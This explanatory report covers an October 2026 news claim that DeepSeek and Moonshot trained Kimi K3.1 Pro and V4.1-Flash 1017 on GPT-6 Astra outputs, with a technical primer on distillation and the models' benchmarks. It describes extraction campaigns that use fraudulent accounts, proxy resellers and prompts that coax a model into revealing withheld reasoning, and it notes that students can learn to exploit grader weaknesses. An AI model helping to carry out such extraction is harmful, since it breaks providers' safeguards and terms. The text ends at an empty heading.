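# The October 2026 report that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

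## What was reported in October 2026, and what does it mean to distill a model?

On 28 October 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading AI developers, had trained their newest models on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the US company OpenAI (*OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*). Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is over who may distill another company's.

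The Information's article is behind a paywall, and only a short opening is free. It reports that demand for Astra, "the most powerful model the company has released", has been strong since early September. It then describes Chinese labs that want to extract Astra's capabilities as "one growing customer base". The free text ends partway through the next sentence, which says DeepSeek and Moonshot "relied ...". Topic labels on the page name the two Chinese models at issue, along with Anthropic, Claude and US export controls. The public knows the rest only from other outlets' summaries.

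*DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (Reuters, 2026) says the two labs "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs, a claim The Information attributed to "people with direct knowledge of the matter". Reuters names two models that benefited: V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgraded DeepSeek model released on 17 October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in the week before the report. The extent of the reliance remains unclear. A Thai-language summary on the news site RYT9 (2026) repeats the claim without saying how many requests or accounts, or how much money, were involved.

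"Direct knowledge" places the sources close to the events but doesn't identify their employers, which affects what they could know. An engineer at one of the Chinese labs would know what went into the training, while someone at OpenAI would know what left OpenAI's servers and would have to infer the rest. The many headlines of the following days add no evidence, since they repeat one report. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) was more careful than most, noting that the allegations "remain unverified by publicly available technical evidence".

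RYT9 reported that none of the three companies had commented by 29 October. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have confirmed or denied the report since. On 20 November, OpenAI addressed distillation in general in a long post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes how it protects its models. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) said that, as a result, attempts to extract the models' internal reasoning succeeded much less often.

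On 30 September, OpenAI had already described a campaign to extract reasoning from its models, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. News outlets differed over how far the accusation went. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that the company had accused Moonshot. *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says more narrowly that OpenAI traced a significant part of the campaign to individuals linked to Moonshot. OpenAI dated the earliest activity to the first week of July, two months before Astra's release, so the campaign must have begun on older models. The October report went further by saying that Astra's outputs were used for two specific products, and by implicating DeepSeek as well as Moonshot.

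These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The claim that Astra was used in the two new models comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published their own claims, based partly on the accounts, payments, and timing and content of requests they saw on their platforms. Outsiders can examine the finished models and the release dates, but they don't have the training data or the server logs.

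### The three companies

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said that people could eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI at first limited it to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

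Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) credits DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, with a big leap in training efficiency in late 2024. In January 2025, the success of its low-cost models set off a $750 billion sell-off in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, The Information reported that March. DeepSeek was suspected of distilling American models before it became famous. Just Security writes that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data from OpenAI's systems.

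Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, by Coutures, Drew and Holmes, K3 was the largest open-source model in the world and topped a well-known coding leaderboard, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3.1 Pro is its successor.

### Teacher and student

Suppose a shop wants a small, cheap model to draft replies to customers' complaints. It sends 10,000 old complaints to a strong model, saves each reply with the complaint that prompted it, and trains the small model to write similar replies. The strong model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The shop needs only the teacher's replies, not access to its inner workings.

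The shop would reach the teacher through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a company's model. A request and its reply make one exchange, and AI companies measure distillation campaigns in exchanges. They charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A 150-word complaint and a 300-word reply therefore come to about 600 tokens, and the shop's whole project to about six million. The US government alleges far larger campaigns. According to Caixin Global (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in a joint report that six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024.

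Six million tokens would be far too few to train the shop's model from scratch. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns language and general knowledge from a large amount of text. Post-training is shorter and shapes skills and behaviour, such as following instructions, writing code that runs or keeping to a plan over a long task. The shop would take an already pretrained model and post-train it on the teacher's replies.

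Large labs appear to do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two aims behind the requests it attributes to Chinese labs. One was to collect good answers for a student model to learn from directly. The other was to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The most prized output is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, which US companies hide or show only in summary.

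The release dates also suggest that Astra's outputs were used in post-training. V4.1-Flash 1017 came out 44 days after Astra, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within about a week. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had at most six or seven weeks to get access to Astra, collect its outputs, train on them and test the result, and OpenAI sold Astra only to businesses for the first part of that time. A late round of post-training could just fit into that schedule, but pretraining a large model from scratch is implausible. If the report is right, the companies most likely used Astra's outputs to refine models that already existed in some form.

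Distilling Astra does not require a copy of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Some developers publish their models' weights. Other developers can customise these open-weight models and run them independently of the company that made them, as NDTV explains using Kimi K3 as an example. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, so outsiders can only send the model requests and read its replies. Distillation needs only those replies, so it does not require a break-in. OpenAI wrote that the operators of the campaign it described in September had manipulated their interactions with the model so that it reproduced reasoning it was supposed to withhold. It said they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or reached stored user conversations.

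### A dispute about permission

In the post accusing three Chinese labs, Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and said that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The US government holds a similar view. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but called large-scale, covert distillation unacceptable.

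Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) makes the fullest attempt to separate authorised from adversarial distillation. It treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when the teacher is an open model whose licence permits it. It describes adversarial distillation as often involving covert or indirect access and often breaking the teacher's terms of use. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the distinction reflects what the owners of teacher models would like. The brief acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has harmless uses, and that a single request may look the same whether it comes from a researcher, a shop or a rival lab.

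Companies describe distillation in terms that suit their interests. Anthropic writes of "illicit" distillation and OpenAI of "adversarial" distillation, and both words imply that the student's maker did something wrong. "Unauthorised" means only that the teacher's owner did not agree.

A lab that pays full price for a model's outputs may still break the terms of sale, even though The Information calls the Chinese labs a "customer base" in the free part of its article. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so labs there cannot buy access directly. Anthropic says these labs use proxy services, which are resellers that pass on requests through accounts that aren't in the customer's name.

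Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This fairly corrects the picture of American invention and Chinese copying. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about permission, because a developer that releases its weights under an open licence has agreed to such use in advance, and OpenAI has not released Astra's weights under such a licence.

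### Timeline

- January 2025: David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, says there is "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models; the date is from Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.
- 12 February 2026: Reuters reports a memo in which OpenAI warns US lawmakers of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
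- Early July 2026: the campaign that OpenAI will describe in September begins.
- Mid-July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- 22 July 2026: Kratsios says that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, as Chiacu reports for Reuters.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, at first to businesses only.
- September 2026: the NSA, the FBI and CISA name DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese developers in their joint report.
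- 30 September 2026: OpenAI publishes its account of the July campaign and links much of it to people connected with Moonshot.
- 12 October 2026: Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the cut in data harvested from Claude at around 90 to 99%, on early evidence.
- 17 October 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash 1017.
- Week of 19 October 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro.
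- 28 October 2026: The Information reports that both new models relied heavily on Astra's outputs.
- 20 November 2026: OpenAI publishes its post on defences against distillation.

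## How does a model learn from another model's answers, and why does the hidden reasoning matter?

The term distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The three researchers worked at Google, where the most accurate systems were often too slow and expensive to run for many users. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, they trained small "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of large "teacher" models. Google owned both, so the researchers could read every number the teacher produced, whereas an outsider who buys access to GPT-6 Astra gets only text.

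### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, so very small probabilities become large enough to learn from.

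Hinton and colleagues thought the small probabilities were worth keeping. In their example, an image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". That ordering reflects much of how the teacher generalises, and it is missing from the plain label "BMW".

Suppose the shop is training a small model to answer complaints, and the reply so far is "We are sorry that your parcel arrived". To keep the arithmetic short, we'll use a vocabulary of only three words.

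| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student's score | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 2 | 57.6% |
| damaged | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 0 | 21.2% |
| purple | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0 | 21.2% |

The student already favours "late" but rates "damaged" and "purple" equally. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here compares the two columns for T = 2:

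L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same temperature. With the numbers in the table, the loss is 3.38, and it would fall to 2.86 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training moves each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between pᵢ and qᵢ, so it raises the scores for "late" and "damaged" and lowers the score for "purple" by a lot. The factor T² keeps these adjustments about the same size when engineers change the temperature. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by adding a second, lightly weighted term for the correct label, and T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant. After training, the student runs at the normal temperature of 1.

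The method worked well on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted a single number in its output layer, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

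### Training on text alone

An API customer doesn't receive these probabilities. The teacher's software computes them to pick each token, and the customer gets the resulting text. Some APIs have offered probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but Hinton's method needs the probabilities of all tokens at every position, and the student must split text into the same tokens as the teacher. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* likewise distinguishes collecting Claude's replies to chosen prompts, which does transfer capability, from having Claude's weights or raw scores.

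The outsider trains on the text itself, by supervised fine-tuning. The loss adds up, token by token, how improbable the teacher's reply was according to the student:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's reply, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the reply. If the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.7 + 0.2 + 2.3 = 3.2, and most of the correction goes to the third token.

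This loss carries less information per word. Suppose the teacher writes "late". The student's probability for "late" goes up, and its probabilities for "damaged" and "purple" go down by the same amount, since neither word appeared. The student can learn that "damaged" is a sensible alternative only from replies in which the teacher chooses it, about 12 in every 100. The teacher would choose "purple" roughly once in 460 replies. With enough samples, the student would still arrive at the teacher's probabilities, but learning from text takes more samples, and a lab that buys tokens pays for each one.

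The student also trains on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Alibaba measured the effect when it trained its Qwen3 models in 2025. A student trained on a teacher's finished texts scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students. The score rose to 74.4% after Alibaba had the student write its own attempts and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for them. Outsiders don't have those probabilities, but they can use substitutes. Microsoft researchers, for example, trained a second model to tell the student's replies from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its replies passed for the teacher's.

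### What a teacher can supply

The shop simply collected good answers from its teacher and fine-tuned on them. A lab would choose its prompts more carefully. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen repeatedly and at scale, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign of distillation. When a question has a known answer, the lab can also discard the teacher's wrong answers. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) did this with two open teachers in *Compress-Distill*. They checked each final answer, tried again when it was wrong, and ended up with about 283,000 correct replies from each teacher.

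Reasoning traces add the steps that led to the answer. If a contest problem's answer is 204 and a student model trains on "204" alone, it has to predict three digits directly from the question, and memorising them may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. The trace breaks the same problem into hundreds of small steps, each fairly predictable from the ones before it. It also contains checks, corrections and abandoned attempts, which a polished answer leaves out.

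In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model can grade them. A simple program is enough to grade a sum with a known result or code that comes with tests. For advice or an essay, a strong model can grade the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts had used Claude for this rubric-based grading.

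DeepSeek explained how scores of this kind become training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model that made it famous. The student writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer i receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four answers with grades of 9, 5, 5 and 1 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. The student's training data need not include any of the grader's own writing. However, the student can learn to write whatever the grader overrates. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to score R1's reasoning tasks and kept model graders for general qualities such as helpfulness.

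Grading a full training run takes many requests. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as barely a substantive experiment by the standards of model training. According to DeepSeek's published figures, its reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, used 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in total. At one grade per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 3% of the answers in such a run.

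Reinforcement learning also needs exercises, which a teacher model can write. Good exercises are scarce because each needs the right difficulty and a reliable way to check the answer. A strong model might take a working program, add a bug and write tests that the repaired program must pass. The student is rewarded for passing the tests, so it can in principle become better at such tasks than the teacher, whereas fine-tuning on the teacher's answers trains it to match them.

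The remaining use of the teacher is to record whole sessions of its work. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by taking actions such as opening files and running commands, reading the results and trying again. A recording of a session, often called a trajectory, contains each action and its result. The student can learn to predict the teacher's actions with the same loss as before. Single answers can't teach much about when to run tests or drop an approach. Anthropic said that all three campaigns it described in February had targeted Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

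### DeepSeek's own comparison

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a direct comparison of learning by imitating another model with learning by practice. It used two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no teacher. The other had only supervised fine-tuning on samples from DeepSeek's R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the number of samples as about 800,000, based on the published model cards.

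On AIME 2024, the copy trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The distilled copy scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers to each problem, so luck in single answers explains little of the gap. But the test has only 30 problems, so a different set might have moved both scores by several points.

Much the same reinforcement learning recipe raised the score of DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same contest. It probably worked less well on the 32-billion-parameter model because a weaker model finds fewer good solutions to reward. If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing from the problem. A teacher's trace supplies a solution that the student would seldom have found alone. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the economical choice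 for small models, and that surpassing the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive licence, and R1 prints its full reasoning trace. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' full traces, so DeepSeek's result with R1 may not hold for a model trained on Astra's or Claude's answers.

### Full reasoning or a summary

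Griot and colleagues tested how much a student loses when it gets less than the whole trace. They had other models rewrite each trace at a fraction of its length, then trained some students on full traces, some on the rewritten ones and some on final answers alone. The table gives the share of test questions that three students got right. The teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, and the students were trained with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

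| Student | Full traces | Cut to about 14% | Cut to about 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

Full traces gave the best results for every combination of teacher, student and training method in the study. The rewritten traces still did surprisingly well, scoring only two to five points lower in these runs with about nine tenths of the text removed. Weaker students usually did worse with original traces cut off at the same length than with rewritten ones, which suggests that a good summary keeps the steps that matter. The answers-only column exaggerates how much hiding the reasoning would hinder a rival lab, because most of the questions were multiple choice and the answer was often a single letter. A paying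 customer of Astra gets a written explanation or working code.

Long software tasks may depend more on the full reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic reported training a Claude model, fresh from pretraining, on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. The model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects, when trained with Opus's full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained with summarised reasoning. With the full reasoning it solved 43 more problems, which cut its failures by about 30%.

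This is good evidence that exact traces are more useful for training than summaries, at least when one Claude model teaches another. It is weaker evidence about what DeepSeek or Moonshot could gain. Two models from one company probably share much of their training data and split text into the same tokens, which may make it easier for the student to learn from the teacher's reasoning. But a student that starts out weaker might have more to gain. The two scores show the difference between two kinds of teaching material, not how much either improved the student compared with having no teacher. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that hidden reasoning is worth protecting.

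OpenAI has the same interest and reached a similar result. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with a light round of reinforcement learning. Students given the exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. Griot and colleagues, who did not share OpenAI's interest, found the same ordering with open models, so the direction of the effect looks solid, though its size varies with the task and the student.

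A lab can still learn a lot from another model's answers without the reasoning traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on recorded agent sessions with the reasoning left blank. An extra term in the loss kept the students from drifting too far from their original behaviour. When allowed to reason again after training, the students did so in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

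They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. Qwen3-4B, a student model with four billion parameters, rose from 7% to 18% after training on the actions of a larger open model. With short summaries of the teacher's reasoning, it reached 35%. The researchers then switched to a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and used only the visible outputs and OpenAI's own reasoning summaries, which the API normally returns. The student reached 48% on AppWorld and rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

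A score of 28% is poor by 2026 standards, but the student was tiny and had started near zero. Given this result, the October report could be true even if neither lab saw any of Astra's hidden reasoning, because ordinary replies, summaries and recorded actions would have been useful on their own.

### What limits imitation

The same training data helps some student models much more than others. When Griot and colleagues adjusted all of a student's weights, using full traces from the Qwen teacher, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 86.6%. Llama 3.1, which is almost the same size, scored 71.5%, and gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model with more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen student, scored 81.5%. All three trained on the same questions and traces, so the gaps must come largely from what each model could do before this training.

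A larger teacher can also produce worse results. Griot and colleagues' other teacher was gpt-oss-120B, which is less than a third the size of the Qwen teacher and wrote traces about half as long. Llama did better with it, scoring 75.4%, and the smallest Qwen student rose from 53.2% to 57.7%. One likely reason is the length of the Qwen traces. Students trained on them sometimes kept reasoning until they hit the output limit, which happened on up to 15% of questions with the weaker students. The strongest student, with 9 billion parameters, scored 86.6% with either teacher. Hinton and colleagues found a related problem in 2015. When they shrank their student to 30 units per layer, it learned best at moderate temperatures, which give little weight to the teacher's faintest distinctions.

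These runs also give a rough check on whether models learn better from a teacher in their own family, which was the worry about Anthropic's experiment, and the results are mixed. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen student did equally well with an OpenAI teacher and a Qwen one, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 84.4% with the OpenAI teacher and 81.5% with the Qwen one.

In some fields a stronger teacher may add nothing. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compared two versions of a model trained in financial reasoning. One learned from a more advanced Chinese model and the other from its own outputs, and both reached the same score. All three researchers work for CTGT, a company with its own finance models to promote, and the study covers one narrow field. Still, it suggests that before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because if a model improves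 after training on Astra's outputs, some of the gain might have come from practice alone.

DeepSeek and Moonshot start with far stronger student models than any in these experiments, so their models should be able to imitate a frontier teacher more closely. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives limits that probably matter more for these labs, namely how many outputs they can obtain and how much computing power they have to train on them. The R1 students needed about 800,000 samples. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges for three Chinese labs, which is 20 times as many, but the two numbers aren't fully comparable because a single agent session can take up dozens of exchanges.

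## What are Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017, and how good are they?

V4.1-Flash 1017 is a retrained version of a model that DeepSeek had released five weeks earlier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. K3.1 Pro is about five times larger, scores higher and costs around eight times as much to use, so the two suit different customers. The prices and scores below come from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis's pages *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*.

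| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | V4.1-Flash 1017 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 23 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables |
| Longest input | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Licence | Moonshot's own | MIT |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $2.00 / $10.00 | $0.30 / $1.20 |
| Average cost of one test task | $2.11 | $0.26 |
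| Intelligence Index score | 55 | 45 |

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. The network contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token, so the model can store a great deal without using all of it at once. V4.1-Flash picks 6 of 384 experts, plus one that is always on, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running open models. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, picks 16 of 896, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

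Anyone can download either model. DeepSeek posted its weights at launch under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. Moonshot at first offered K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and API, but promised to release the weights by 4 November. It has since posted them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Some news reports rounded this to three trillion.

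V4.1-Flash 1017's files take up about 511 gigabytes, and according to vLLM they fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. K3.1 Pro's weights would need about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, which is more than that server's memory. Both models need so much hardware that most customers will rent them by the token.

### How a "Flash" model became DeepSeek's best

DeepSeek previewed its V4 family in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller, faster, cheaper Flash. TechRound reported that V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters and used 49 billion for each token, while V4 Flash had 284 billion and used 13 billion.

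V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. It kept the Flash name but had nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Flash. DeepSeek introduced it as "the smallest model in our new architecture family", which suggests that larger ones will follow. DeepSeek told customers that the new model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. From 14 September it sent all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash and billed them at the lower rate, according to TechNode (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* noted that nobody outside the company had verified the benchmark results yet, and that the model trailed on hard reasoning. The Flash name, which had marked a budget line, is now misleading because the model in the October report was the best that DeepSeek offered.

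DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents. An agent that fixes a bug may read hundreds of pages of code and error messages to write a few lines, so most of the computation goes into reading. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a 40-layer network split into halves. The first half does most of the reading, with 8 billion parameters active per token. The whole network runs only when the model writes, with 16 billion active.

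A language model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid computing them again. DeepSeek compressed this store to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4 Flash used, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte. The 196 billion extra parameters are in tables where the model looks up runs of two to four tokens, which takes very little computation.

The report describes the training data in general terms. It says DeepSeek pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, then post-trained it with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "on-policy distillation". DeepSeek writes that this post-training recipe contained "no algorithmic innovation" and attributes the improvement to data, in particular to automated systems that produce practice tasks and the simulated environments in which the model attempts them.

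Alibaba used on-policy distillation for Qwen3. The usual form of this method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a closed model such as Astra could not be the teacher. Labs commonly use the method to combine or shrink their own models.

DeepSeek wrote that the September version could match closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The second figure is hard to take at face value, because the model failed more than two thirds of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which an agent has to finish realistic jobs by typing commands into a computer. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap there and attributed it to a lack of expert knowledge. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* pointed out that DeepSeek's comparison table left out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier and which scored far higher on that test.

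### What changed on 17 October

The number 1017 is a date, 17 October. DeepSeek has often labelled updates this way, for example R1-0528 in May 2025. According to vLLM, the update differs from the September release only in its weights, and has the same architecture, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Any difference between the two versions' answers therefore comes from training, which makes them unusually useful for a before-and-after comparison.

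| Test | September version | 1017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2% | 42.3% | +11.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8% | 42.6% | +5.8 |

These are DeepSeek's own figures. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, and "without tools" means the model couldn't search the web or run code. According to DataNorth, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The update therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between V4.1-Flash and Astra on this test in 37 days.

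DeepSeek also reports gains in reasoning, coding and visual tasks, along with shorter answers, which make the model cheaper to use. The release note, DeepSeek (2026), mentions only one training method, "reinforcement learning with self-feedback", which the company used to make the model better at building whole projects such as games and 3D scenes. Presumably the model evaluated its own work and was trained on those evaluations. The note also describes the model as optimised for particular coding tools, including DeepSeek's own and two from the Chinese company Tencent.

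The jump was not unusual for DeepSeek. An earlier update to the smaller V4 Flash, labelled 0731, gained far more over the April preview, according to a table NVIDIA published with the model. V4 Flash went from 61.8% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier predecessor of the test above, and from 7.3% to 54.4% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. The two updates aren't directly comparable, because a model that starts at 7% has more room for easy gains than one that already does well. But DeepSeek had clearly found ways to improve a Flash model quickly before OpenAI released Astra in September.

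### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and released its weights on 27 July. It was close to the best closed models from the start. It scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 84.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*.

An independent test of office work gave similar results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tested how well models produced spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of private files, and rated the results with Elo scores, as in chess. K3 scored 1543, second to Fable 5 at 1574. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 816. But K3 was slow, taking almost an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

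The US government says that K3 itself owed much to distillation from Claude. NVIDIA, which also hosts K3, notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected them.

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro three months after K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it "a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute". The company ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once and rebuilt much of the supporting software so that extra computing power would keep improving the model. The input price fell from $3 to $2 per million tokens and the output price from $15 to $10.

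Moonshot is aiming at long coding projects, 3D design and financial research. In one of its internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human on top of an open anatomical model. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. The model tested and revised the figure's controller over 167 rounds until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot chose which demonstration to publish, and demonstrations like this show what a model can do at its best.

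Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Its figure for Astra is slightly higher than OpenAI's own, so Moonshot does not seem to have tested Astra under unfavourable conditions. On Moonshot's private test of long coding jobs, which outsiders can't repeat, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, a modest gain over K3's 55.95%.

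Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, stressed that Moonshot had published a launch post, not a technical report. He also pointed out an unusual passage in which Moonshot says it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

### Independent scores

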